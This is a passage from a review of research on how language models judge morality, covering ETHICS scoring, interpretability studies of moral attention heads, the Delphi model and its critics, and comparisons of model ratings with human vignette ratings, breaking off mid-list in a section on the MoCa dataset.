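ETHICS remains a common test, and researchers later used it to train and test Delphi, a model of everyday moral judgement. Recent scores are hard to compare with the originals because the scoring has changed. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses only the short common-sense items and counts only those on which the model gives a definite answer, so a model can have higher accuracy if it gives no definite answer on difficult items.

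The scores in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) seem to be for single items. A language model without task examples scored 70.8% on common sense, 70.1% on utilitarianism, 86.8% on virtue, 50.1% on justice and 49.7% on deontology. The virtue score is less impressive than it looks, because a program that rejected every trait would get 80% of single items right. The same program would score zero under the original rule. The justice and deontology scores did not change when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less consequentialist, so the model may have given the same answer to every item in each of those two sections.

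Larger models do better. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested models on translations of ETHICS, using F1 scores weighted by how common each answer is. On one part, OLMo-32B scored 0.95 in English but 0.33 in Hindi, while Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.93 in English and 0.81 in Hindi. A high English score may therefore not carry over to other languages.

Newer models' training data may also include the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues put the dataset on a public website in 2020, and the Reddit posts were online with their verdicts even earlier. Unlike the dilemmas that Russo and colleagues rewrote and filtered, the original items have no protection against this, so a high score could reflect memorisation as well as prediction.

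### Moral content or cue words

Even on an unseen item, a model might get the right answer by reacting to particular words. Hendrycks and colleagues tried to prevent this by collecting pairs of similar texts with different labels. Word averaging still reached 62.9% on the normal common-sense test, and BERT-base was sensitive to details that should not matter much. It gave a 55% probability that advising Lauren to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong, but 46% when her name was Ruth.

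In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) looked inside 14 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. They asked whether the parts that affect a moral answer respond to moral content, to good and bad conduct of any kind, or to the word "morally".

The test items were pairs of short phrases that differed in only a few words. Some pairs were about morality, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others involved prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the use of evidence, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. A third set described better and worse things, such as harvests, without judging anyone's conduct. Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed: 80 moral, 107 about other norms and 40 descriptive. The models completed each phrase with and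 without the word "morally", and their answers were the probabilities they assigned to words such as "right" and "wrong".

The researchers focused on attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. They ran a model on the worse phrase but copied in the output of one head from its run on the better phrase. The change in the answer is the effect of that head. To compare pairs, they divided it by the total for all heads:

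share of a head = size of its effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects.

An earlier search had identified ten heads in each model that seemed moral. With the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms, a ratio of 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). Researchers who compared moral phrases only with neutral ones in earlier searches could easily have mistaken such heads for specifically moral ones.

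Liga and colleagues then tested the ten heads on 400 short ETHICS scenarios, half acceptable and half unacceptable. Removing the heads reduced the gap between the models' scores for the two groups by a median of 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. So a correct answer on ETHICS depends partly on heads also used in evaluating manners and camping preparations.

These heads remain important without the word "morally", so they do more than detect it. The researchers also examined patterns of internal activity that had seemed to mark moral content, but these mostly followed the word. When a phrase about a harvest ended in "is morally", the patterns were 70% to 99% as active as for a moral phrase. Without the word, their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level.

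The models also hold information about which norm is involved. When completing "is a matter of", they chose the annotators' category for 81% to 92% of prompts, where chance is 20%. In seven of the eight models tested, removing this information weakened the preference for the better moral phrase by 2% to 11% and affected other phrases less or not at all. Moral content therefore seems to contribute to the verdict, but much less than general evaluation does.

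General evaluation may be enough for most of ETHICS, because in a clear-cut item the bad act is usually also the wrong one. It is less likely to be enough for the footbridge case, where both options are bad and people disagree about which is worse.

The study covered only short English phrases and models with at most 14 billion parameters, and it gave chat models plain text instead of a conversation. When the models had to choose between two labelled options, as in a trolley survey, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

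### How models represent a moral conflict

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, studied conflicts directly in three open-weight models. He used six categories from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory of moral concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each category, he trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to separate moral sentences from similar neutral ones. Each probe's weights form a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.

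In the main model, OLMo-2 1B, the six arrows had an average cosine of about 0.26. Arrows for six non-moral properties, including sentiment, tense and topic, averaged 0.013. The moral categories are thus distinct but have something in common. This fits the results of Liga and colleagues, because the non-moral properties did not include etiquette, prudence or other norms. The common part could be a response to good and bad conduct in general or to emotional content. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that he did not test the second explanation.

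He then used a language model to generate 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of categories. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, so care conflicts with authority. New probes separated dilemmas from neutral sentences with 94.2% accuracy on average, but each was tested on only about four examples, and this figure uses the best of the model's 16 layers.

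To test whether a dilemma is represented as a combination of its two categories, he measured how much of the dilemma's arrow lies in the plane formed by the two category arrows. On average, 11.8% of the arrow's squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4.4% for planes formed by unrelated categories. The dilemma's representation therefore slightly reflects both categories, and in most cases the two contribute about equally.

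Reblitz-Richardson interprets the remaining 88% as a representation of moral tension. He also attributes much of the difference between dilemmas and single-category sentences to style, since the dilemmas are small stories and the other sentences are plain statements. Style is at least as likely an explanation. His probes compared dilemmas with neutral text, so they could succeed by detecting any moral story, even one without a conflict. Stories in the same style with only one moral concern would be a better comparison. He also collected no human verdicts on the dilemmas, so the results don't show whether these representations could help predict how people would judge the nurse.

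## Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday judgements

Delphi, a program from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, responds to any short text a user types in, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues chose and checked the items in ETHICS in advance. Delphi answers "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news". The institute released a preprint and a public demo website on 14 October 2021. The peer-reviewed paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), presents Delphi as a predictor of the moral judgements of people in the United States.

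Delphi's website soon became known for its mistakes. AI Weirdness, a website about odd machine behaviour, got the answer "it's okay" for stealing a giraffe from the zoo "if it's a really awesome giraffe". According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* (2022), Delphi approved of telling a Christian that God does not exist but called it wrong to tell a Muslim the same thing. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır report in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) that the researchers then stated more clearly that Delphi's website was only a research demonstration, and updated the software to prevent racist and sexist answers. Users shared these answers because they were absurd, so these examples show some kinds of mistake Delphi made but not how often it made them.

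### How people's judgements became training data

Delphi was trained on a collection called the Commonsense Norm Bank. *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), a version of the preprint, describes the collection as a moral textbook for machines. Yejin Choi, who supervised the project, similarly argued in GeekWire's *Teaching artificial intelligence right from wrong* that people should teach AI as they teach children, because systems that learn only from raw text reflect many human biases.

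The researchers assembled the Norm Bank from existing datasets. The preprint used five, including the one by Lourie and colleagues, from which Delphi learned to compare two actions. The 2025 paper sets those comparisons aside and concentrates on the other four datasets.

| Source | Examples in the Norm Bank | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
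| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories, each with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Social media posts with labels for offensiveness |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short, clear-cut scenarios from the common-sense part |

Moral Stories builds on Social Chemistry, so about 97% of the Norm Bank goes back to a single dataset. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in their critique of Delphi, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, that all the sources also took at least some situations from Reddit.

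Jiang and colleagues turned this material into questions and answers. For example, they paired the rule of thumb "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with the correct answer, "yes, it is kind". A partly automatic procedure also reversed this rule to "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with the answer "no, it is kind". This produced 478,000 statements for Delphi to agree or disagree with.

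The other 1.2 million examples describe conduct, and each has two answers. One is a class, which can be positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning the choice is up to the person. The other is a short phrase such as "it is rude". To get more examples, the researchers combined an action with a situation or an intention, rephrased it as a question ("Should I yell at my co-worker?"), and varied the grammar, punctuation and capital letters.

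The figure of 1.7 million therefore counts examples, not separate human judgements. One person's judgement can appear as a statement, as its reversal, as a question and in a longer version that adds a situation. Delphi could do well on a held-out example if a variant of it was in the training data. The researchers don't say in their account of the methods whether they kept all variants of a judgement on the same side of the split between training and test data.

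Fraser and colleagues had no direct access to the people who supplied the judgements, but they relied on the source papers to describe them as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. They add that American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk tend to be younger and poorer than the general population and more likely to support the Democrats, though they had no information about the politics of these particular workers.

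The researchers started with T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers. They used a version called Unicorn, which had already been trained further on questions about common sense. Moral judgements often depend on common sense. For example, anyone judging whether to let a child touch an electric socket with a coin has to know that it is dangerous. Fine-tuning Unicorn on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours and four passes through the data.

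### What counted as a correct answer

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right on 92.8% of held-out examples, compared with 60.2% to 79.5% for language models not trained on the Norm Bank. Nautilus reported the 2021 preprint's figures as 92.1% for Delphi and 52.3% for GPT-3.

The researchers scored Delphi's answers in two ways, and the paper is unclear about which one produced the 92.8%. The automatic method compares each answer with the label stored in the Norm Bank, using a test set of 98,627 examples. In the other method, three crowdworkers judge whether Delphi's written answer is plausible for each of 1,000 of these examples, and the majority decides. The paper's text describes the 92.8% as agreement with stored labels, but the caption of the chart that shows it attributes the scores to human raters. The caption is more specific, so the figure is probably a plausibility score.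 A separate figure of 93.2%, from an experiment on the amount of training data, is probably agreement with stored labels.

The two methods can give very different results when people disagree. If a case divides people evenly, a predictor scored against one person's stored label will be wrong about half the time. But raters might accept both "it's okay" and "it's wrong" for the same case, so a predictor could get a perfect score on contested cases without identifying the more common answer. The raters also saw Delphi's answer before they decided, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

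In the automatic scoring, Jiang and colleagues also merged the positive and discretionary classes, because the boundary between them is often unclear. Calling an act good therefore counts as correct even if its stored label is discretionary, meaning that the choice is up to the person. This is reasonable for an example like driving a friend to the airport, but in the switch case it would treat "the bystander should divert the trolley" and "the bystander may divert the trolley" as the same answer.

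Part of the gap between Delphi and the other models comes from their unfamiliarity with the task. GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no solved examples in its prompt and 82.8% with some. The model itself did not change, so it must already have contained much of the relevant knowledge. With examples, GPT-3 also outscored the newer GPT-3.5 (79.4%) and GPT-4 (79.5%), which received none. The paper compares Delphi with no model later than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and language models have improved too much since then to assume that the ranking still holds.

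Delphi did well with only a small part of the Norm Bank. With 0.1% of the training examples, fewer than 2,000, it reached 86.9% accuracy, and with all of them it reached 93.2%. A thousand times more data roughly halved the error rate, from 13.1% to 6.8%. Training examples that are variants of test examples can't explain most of Delphi's success, since the 0.1% sample would contain variants of few test examples. They could still account for some of the improvement from more data.

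The results only partly support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that AI systems need explicit teaching from moral textbooks. Some task-specific training clearly helped, but the underlying model seems to have already had most of what Delphi needed, and a very small set of training examples was enough to bring it out.

### Adding context to a simple act

Variety in the training examples also mattered. The researchers trained one model only on simple acts, such as "speaking", and another on a mixture that included acts with added detail, such as "speaking loudly in a library". The model trained on the mixture scored higher, 89.7% against 87.1%, even though its training set was one-seventh the size.

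Delphi's developers tested whether it could handle new combinations by writing 259 cases that add context to a simple act. Delphi's answer to "killing a bear" is "it's wrong", but its answer is "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. Delphi labels throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous, and throwing a meatball as rude.

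Delphi was 16.1% more accurate than GPT-3 on these cases. When context was added, its answers always moved in the same direction as those of the human participants, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. Forecasting how many people will approve of an act requires the size as well as the direction.

Delphi's training also helped on other tests. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples from each part of ETHICS, it outperformed Unicorn and the original T5 by 2.5% to 100.9%. These are relative improvements, so the largest means Delphi scored about twice as high as the model it was compared with, which is easier when that model's score is low.

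### A procedure from 1951

Jiang and colleagues trace their method to the "decision procedure for ethics" that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951. As they describe it, a philosopher would present many moral cases to many people and look for common patterns in their judgements, which would reveal the values behind them. Rawls never carried this out, and it would have been unrealistic with the technology of the time. The researchers see the laboratory studies of Mikhail and others, some fifty years later, as small-scale versions of the idea, and Delphi as a large-scale one.

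The researchers give two reasons for starting from examples instead of principles. First, machines have trouble applying abstract rules when the rules conflict. Someone who lies to protect a loved one's feelings breaks the rule against lying but follows the rule against hurting loved ones, and neither rule settles which should prevail. Second, researchers who write down principles have to rely on their own values when choosing them. Using examples from many people reduces this influence but, as the researchers admit, doesn't remove it, because they still had to decide which datasets to include and how to label the answers.

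Delphi carries out only part of Rawls's procedure, because the patterns it learns from people's judgements are spread over 11 billion numbers that nobody can read as principles. Anyone can read Mikhail's rules and see why they forbid diverting the trolley in the loop case, but those rules don't cover many of the everyday situations that Delphi judges.

Rawls later decided that people's judgements were not enough. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that ethical theory has to work "from both ends". He thought we should sometimes revise a principle to fit people's firm judgements, and sometimes revise a widely held judgement because it conflicts with justice. Philosophers call this process reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi works only from people's judgements, and they present its failures as evidence that it also needs principles.

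### Rights, customs and genocide

To measure social bias in Delphi, the researchers combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 descriptions of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has all of these rights and counted any output that disagreed with a statement as bias. This happened for 1.3% of the statements. The rate was 6.1% for statements about economic groups, such as poor or homeless people, and zero for those about gender and sexual orientation.

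When the researchers inserted "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", the failure rate fell to 0.2%. Many of the original failures may therefore have been descriptions of the world rather than moral judgements. For example, denying that people in North Korea have a certain right could describe the country without approving of it. Disagreements about homeless people and North Koreans remained even with "should", and these are harder to explain as descriptions.

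A low failure rate on these statements also doesn't rule out other biases. Delphi's different answers about Christians and Muslims concern how to treat people in conversation, so none of the statements would have revealed them.

Delphi's knowledge of customs is uneven. It correctly labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam. But it called eating with the left hand normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean. In such cases, it seems to have defaulted to American norms.

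Delphi's most relevant error for dilemmas involves weighing harms against benefits. Jiang and colleagues give "performing genocide if it creates jobs" as an example of an unusual query that leads Delphi to make mistakes people rarely would. They say the Norm Bank contains too few examples of such trade-offs. Its examples mainly concern everyday conduct, so many involve a good purpose that excuses a minor wrong, but few involve an enormous wrong done for a small benefit. Trolley cases also require weighing harms against benefits, so a score of over 90% on the Norm Bank gives little reason to expect similar accuracy on them.

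The researchers first tried to reduce these failures by adding more data. They selected 78,131 queries that users had typed into the website, including 13,000 related to gender and 16,000 related to race. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers used this material to train a new version, Delphi+. It failed on 0.7% of the rights statements, compared with 1.3% for Delphi, and on 0.1% when the statements used "should", compared with 0.2%.

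Delphi's developers describe adding the extra data as approximating top-down guidance, because they chose the topics deliberately. But crowdworkers still supplied the answers, so if most of them had shared a prejudice, the extra data would have reinforced it.

### Keeping the least inconsistent set of judgements

The second remedy was a hybrid system that combines Delphi's answers with written rules. The rules come from ten moral principles by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". Jiang and colleagues say they don't endorse his theory over others, and that other rules could replace his.

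The system first has a language model paraphrase the case and splits the sentence into parts, such as "killing a bear" and "save your child" in "Killing a bear to save your child". Delphi then labels the whole case, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative. A program called COMET lists likely causes and effects of the event, and the system counts the words in this list that relate to Gert's principles. One rule labels an act neutral if the list points more strongly to protecting life than to killing.

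The labels usually conflict, so the system looks for the set of judgements that gives the highest value of

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ.

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps judgement i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the judgement's weight. The second sum covers only pairs of judgements that conflict, and xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the system keeps both. Dropping a judgement therefore lowers the total by its weight but raises it by 1 for each conflict this removes. The weight is 3 for Delphi's label for the whole case or a paraphrase of it, and 1 for its label for a part of the case or for a rule.

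The table applies this to a simplified version of the bear case, with invented labels.

| Judgement | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi on "killing a bear to save your child" | neutral | 3 |
| Delphi on "defending your child by killing a bear" | neutral | 3 |
| Delphi on "killing a bear" | negative | 1 |
| Delphi on "save your child" | positive | 1 |
| Strict rule: any killing is bad | negative | 1 |
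| Balanced rule: killing may be justified to protect life | neutral | 1 |

Suppose the strict rule conflicts with the balanced rule and with Delphi's labels for the whole case and the paraphrase, and there are no other conflicts. Keeping all six judgements gives 10 points for the weights and none for the three conflicts. Dropping the strict rule gives 9 points for the remaining weights and 3 for resolving the conflicts, a total of 12. Keeping the strict rule and dropping everything that conflicts with it gives only 6. The system therefore drops the strict rule and takes a majority vote among the other five judgements. Three are neutral, one is positive and one is negative, so the answer is neutral, meaning the decision is up to the parent.

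The same method can override Delphi's label. In an example from the paper, Delphi labels "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but it labels two paraphrases negative and the rules are also negative, so the system's final answer is negative. A user can trace this answer through the list of judgements, which is impossible with Delphi alone.

To test the hybrid system, the researchers collected morally charged queries from the website that were difficult for Delphi, and took the majority verdict of five annotators as the correct answer. The hybrid was 3.7 points more accurate than Delphi on these queries and 2.0 points less accurate on a sample from the Norm Bank. Part of the gain comes from choosing cases that were difficult for one model, as with the hard test set in ETHICS.

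The hybrid also falls short of Rawls's second end, which was that principles should be able to overturn a common belief. The system decides by a vote in which each rule has a third of the weight of Delphi's label for the whole case. The test measures success by agreement with annotators, which makes sense for predicting judgements but not for correcting them, because a rule that correctly overturned a widespread prejudice would lower the score.

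### Delphi's answers to trolley cases and questionnaires

Fraser and colleagues adapted questionnaires that psychologists use with people to find out what principles, if any, Delphi had learned. They typed the questions into version 1.0.4 of its website. One questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, covers the ideas that everyone's welfare counts equally and that harming someone can be justified for a greater good. Delphi agreed with every item on equal welfare and with none of the items on harm for a greater good.

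They therefore expected it to reject both kinds of trolley sacrifice. Delphi's answer to "Should you push him?" in the footbridge case was "It's not ok", but its answer in the switch case was "It's ok". Delphi also rejected the sacrifice in eight other dilemmas, including ones involving a hospital, a submarine and a burning building.

Delphi's answer to the switch case matches the 81% majority in Awad and colleagues' study. Its answer to the footbridge case matches the 49% minority in that study, though it agrees with the large majorities in many older ones. The difference between the two answers fits both Mikhail's rules and the theory that physical contact is what matters. Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi may have reacted to the wording, since "push him" is more violent than "pull the switch". The loop case, where the bystander still pulls a switch, would have helped to separate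 these explanations, but they did not include it.

On the other questionnaires, Delphi's answers gave more weight to individual freedom than to community or religion, and more to care and fairness than to loyalty, authority and purity. Earlier research had found similar priorities among young, liberal, highly educated Americans. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi reflects the values of the kind of people who labelled its training data.

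This is plausible, but the questionnaires are weak evidence for it. Delphi agreed with every statement in one section and with every rewording of those statements, so Fraser and colleagues had to base the scores on its responses to mildly opposed versions, such as "I am rarely proud of my country's history" in place of "I am proud of my country's history". The scores therefore partly measure how Delphi handles words like "rarely", and nobody gave the reworded questions to people for comparison.

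Some answers also didn't fit the pattern. Delphi labelled the acts in all five stories about disgusting but harmless behaviour as wrong, including one in which a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. People who judge mainly by harm and personal freedom usually don't consider such acts wrong. In another test, Delphi labelled 11 of 16 breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. In an earlier study, 330 people rated such breaches an average of 0.2 on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4.

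Differences in wording also produced contradictory answers. Delphi gave negative answers both to the claim that an act can never be wrong if it follows society's traditions and to the claim that such an act may be wrong. People contradict themselves too, but Fraser and colleagues cite the argument that users can expect consistency from an algorithm because it is more like a policy than a person.

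They also object that Delphi gives one answer where people are divided. An early version responded to "aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while version 1.0.4 responded "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal. The poll was about law, not morality, but either answer will misrepresent the views of a large group.

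A model like Delphi can represent disagreement. Talat and colleagues assume that Delphi was trained to minimise cross-entropy, the measure that Lourie and colleagues prefer, or something similar. If the training data included every person's answer to each situation, the model would do best by giving each answer a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. However, Delphi's sources often reduced several people's answers to one label before training, and the website displayed only one answer.

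Jiang and colleagues don't cite this study in their 2025 paper, but they concede its main point about the annotators. They write that Delphi represents a limited part of the population and that future datasets should draw on people around the world. They also defend accuracy as a reasonable measure of which model best reflects average human judgement, particularly in ambiguous cases. Accuracy does measure how well a model predicts the majority verdict, but not how well it predicts the distribution of responses.

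### Is a predicted judgement also a prescription?

Talat and colleagues think better data would not solve the problem, and they describe models like Delphi as "unsafe at any accuracy". They also complain that much of the Norm Bank isn't about morality. Delphi called drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, which is a matter of health. It answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant, a medical question, and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, a religious one.

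In their 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that they deliberately included social norms of all kinds because some moral psychologists doubt that a coherent line separates moral norms from conventional ones. This justifies a broad dataset, but it doesn't explain the answer about ketchup. The people in that study thought such behaviour was hardly wrong, so Delphi's answer was a bad prediction.

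Delphi judges short phrases with no information about who is acting or why, and some phrases have more than one meaning. "Stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", an example from the Delphi preprint, could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim is holding it. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Even a perfect predictor of answers to written cases might therefore predict behaviour badly.

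Talat and colleagues mainly argue that Delphi can't be purely descriptive, whatever its makers intend. Psychologists who study moral opinion survey people and report the results, whereas Delphi outputs a judgement that something is wrong. Since a moral judgement is a claim about how things ought to be, they argue that a model that produces one is prescribing. The diversity of the training data then becomes a problem, because conflicting views can all be included in a description of public opinion but make a set of prescriptions inconsistent.

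This isn't true of every predictive model. Someone can predict that most American crowdworkers would call an act wrong without accepting that verdict. But Delphi's output is "it's wrong", and only a disclaimer on the website mentions the crowdworkers. Showing the estimated share of people who gave each answer would have avoided much of the confusion.

Jiang and colleagues used Delphi to choose the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, and others have used it to steer programs away from harmful actions in text-based games. In both cases, Delphi's predictions determine what another program does, so they function as norms even if every one of them accurately describes what people think.

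Talat and colleagues also object to averaging people's moral judgements. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight is often close to the truth because the ox has one true weight, which anyone can check. They argue that morality has no such answer to check against, and that majorities have supported slavery and discrimination. Societies changed their views through dissent and debate, and a model trained on the opinions of one moment can't take part in either. Delphi alone can't settle the broader question of whether agreement among many people is ever evidence for a moral verdict.

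Jiang and colleagues respond to critics, including Talat and colleagues, who stress how personal and varied morality is. They cite research in law, anthropology and psychology that has found important similarities between societies' moral systems, which suggests that a machine could learn widely shared norms. This answers the worry that there is nothing stable to predict, but not Talat and colleagues' main concern, which is that almost everyone in a society can agree and still be wrong, and a model that learned from them would repeat the error.

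It is also unclear who would be responsible for a model's judgements. Crowdworkers can answer for their own judgements but can't control how a model later uses them, and the model can't be held responsible. If a company built such a model into a product, someone harmed by its decision might not know whom to challenge. Talat and colleagues would prefer to make machines safe the way seat belts make cars safe, without giving them moral judgement. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions, and leave theorists and society to debate whether a successor ever should.

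## Language models answering psychologists' moral vignettes

General-purpose language models can rate moral vignettes without Delphi's special training. Psychologists have written many vignettes for their experiments and published people's average ratings, which researchers can compare with a model's ratings of the same vignettes. Many vignettes come in versions that differ in a single feature, so researchers can also check whether a model's answers change when people's do. In some experiments, respondents also rated the character's motives, so researchers can compare how people and models explain the same act.

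### Matching the average

In 2023, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with people's in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, using 464 scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios included yelling at a waiter, stealing a parking space and saving someone from being hit by a car. Each prompt contained some rated examples (four drawn from a set of 16, according to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*), and the model rated a new scenario from very immoral to very moral. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95, and it outperformed Delphi. In one of the five datasets, its ratings also correlated above 0.93 with the averages of men, women and different age groups. The researchers checked whether GPT-3.5 had memorised the scenarios and concluded that it had not.

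The choice of scenarios helps explain the high correlation. Almost everyone rates saving a life far above yelling at a waiter, so a model can achieve a high correlation just by separating good acts from bad ones. If the human averages were spread evenly over the whole scale, a model that gave one rating to every act in the good half and a lower one to every act in the bad half would still correlate with them at about 0.87. Only the improvement from 0.87 to 0.95 would then be evidence that the model can tell a bad act from a worse one.

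GPT-3.5 differed from people on some acts that involve competing moral considerations. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and it rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models do best when a judgement depends on obvious features, such as an intentional agent, some damage and a vulnerable victim. Most of the 464 scenarios describe a single act rather than a conflict between considerations, so the 0.95 correlation probably overstates how well the model would predict judgements about dilemmas like the footbridge case.

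### A perfect correlation with every rating wrong

Suppose people give three acts average ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and a model rates them 3, 3.5 and 4. The correlation is exactly 1, because the model's rating rises by half a point each time the human rating rises by one. But the model's ratings are too high, by 2, 1.5 and 1 points. They also make the acts look more alike, since they cover one point of the scale and people's cover two. A researcher who had the human ratings could correct the model's by doubling them and subtracting 5, but someone who used the model instead of asking people would not know that a correction was necessary.

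In a preregistered study published in 2025, Matthew Grizzard and colleagues looked for errors that can't be detected from correlations alone. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises the results. The study compared two models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with the average ratings of 940 people. The models were the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion and colleagues had used and the newer GPT-4o. The correlations were again very high, and *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) describes them as almost perfect. But the models' ratings differed clearly from the human average in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

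The models also used few distinct ratings for the 60 situations. One used nine and the other 16, whereas the human averages had 57 different values. The models gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently. Part of this contrast arises because an average over many people can easily be 2.37 or 2.41, while a model that gives one rating may well choose a round number. That would not explain why the models rated good acts too high and bad ones too low.

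### A repeat with newer models

Dillion, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026). They recruited 727 people who matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, and collected ratings of 144 scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). Half of the scenarios came from the 2023 study. The rest were new versions with a different meaning, for example with more harm or a more vulnerable victim, and the models were unlikely to have encountered these versions in training.

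The models' correlations with the human averages ranged from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5, which dates from August 2025. On the new versions alone, they ranged from 0.89 to 0.95, so memorised scenarios can't explain most of the agreement. GPT-5 had the highest correlation but not the smallest errors. Its root-mean-square error was 1 point, compared with about 0.75 for Qwen-3-32B, an open-weight model.

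The researchers found no significant bias in GPT-5's ratings, which on average were neither higher nor lower than people's. GPT-5 could still show the pattern that Grizzard and colleagues found, because ratings that are too high for good acts and too low for bad ones can cancel out. Its ratings were typically off by about a point, so the errors must have cancelled out in some way.

Dillion and colleagues also show that a statistically significant difference from the human averages can be too small to matter much. When they randomly split the human respondents in half, the two halves' averages differed by 0.23 points per scenario. This difference was significantly greater than zero in all 1,000 repetitions, although both halves came from the same population. A model therefore has to be judged by the size of its errors, and GPT-5's seem to be several times larger than 0.23 points.

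Schröder and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that altered the meaning of 30 scenarios from the 2023 study, and the models matched people less well on the new versions. Dillion and colleagues reply that some of these versions made little sense, such as one in which somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten. They collected new human ratings for both versions and found that the models' errors were 1.08 points larger on the reworded ones. After they adjusted for how much people disagreed about each scenario and how confusing people found it, the difference fell to 0.44 points and was no longer significant. But with only 30 pairs of scenarios, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible both with no remaining difference and with one as large as before.

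The 2026 study also tested several ways to estimate the response distribution. The method that Russo and colleagues used, asking a model the same question many times and counting its answers, was consistently among the worst. Models generally did better when asked what share of people would choose each rating, or when asked for the mean and the standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings vary. The best method depended on the model. GPT-5 estimated the shares well, while Qwen estimated them poorly and gave usable answers for only 81 of the 144 scenarios.

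GPT-5's estimates of the standard deviation correlated with the true values at 0.53, so they contained some information about which scenarios divide people. Its stated confidence in its ratings did not predict their accuracy; the correlation between confidence and error was −0.02.

### When may a rule be broken?

A model can also agree closely with people on averages even when its answers depend on different details from theirs. MoralExceptQA, a 2022 dataset by Zhijing Jin and others, tests this with stories about exceptions to rules. Most people would probably let someone go to the front of a café queue to ask for a spoon, but not to order lunch, although written rules about queues don't include this exception. The stories vary such details, and a model has to predict whether people will accept the exception. They cover rules against jumping a queue, interfering with someone's property and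 jumping into a swimming pool with a big splash.

The dataset comes with a prompting method, MoralCoT, that draws on research into how people decide about exceptions to rules. The prompt takes the model through a series of questions about whether the act breaks a rule, what the rule is for, and who would be better or worse off. The model then judges whether breaking the rule is acceptable.

This prompt raised InstructGPT's F1 score but lowered GPT-4's in the comparison by Kwon and colleagues. Its questions may have supplied considerations that InstructGPT would have missed, but made GPT-4 give too much weight to a fixed list when it could already predict people's answers fairly well. If so, a prompt based on a psychological theory is useful mainly for weaker models, and its success with one model is poor evidence that people reason as the theory claims.

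### Changing one feature at a time

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, used stories that psychologists and philosophers had written to isolate particular influences on moral judgement. They collected 62 moral stories from four papers and got 25 people to say whether the act in each was permissible. Two experts then coded the stories for five features:

- whether the harm is a means to the good outcome or a side effect, the distinction behind the principle of double effect;
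- whether the agent acts on the victim or on the thing that causes the harm;
- whether the agent uses personal force;
- whether the victim would have been harmed anyway;
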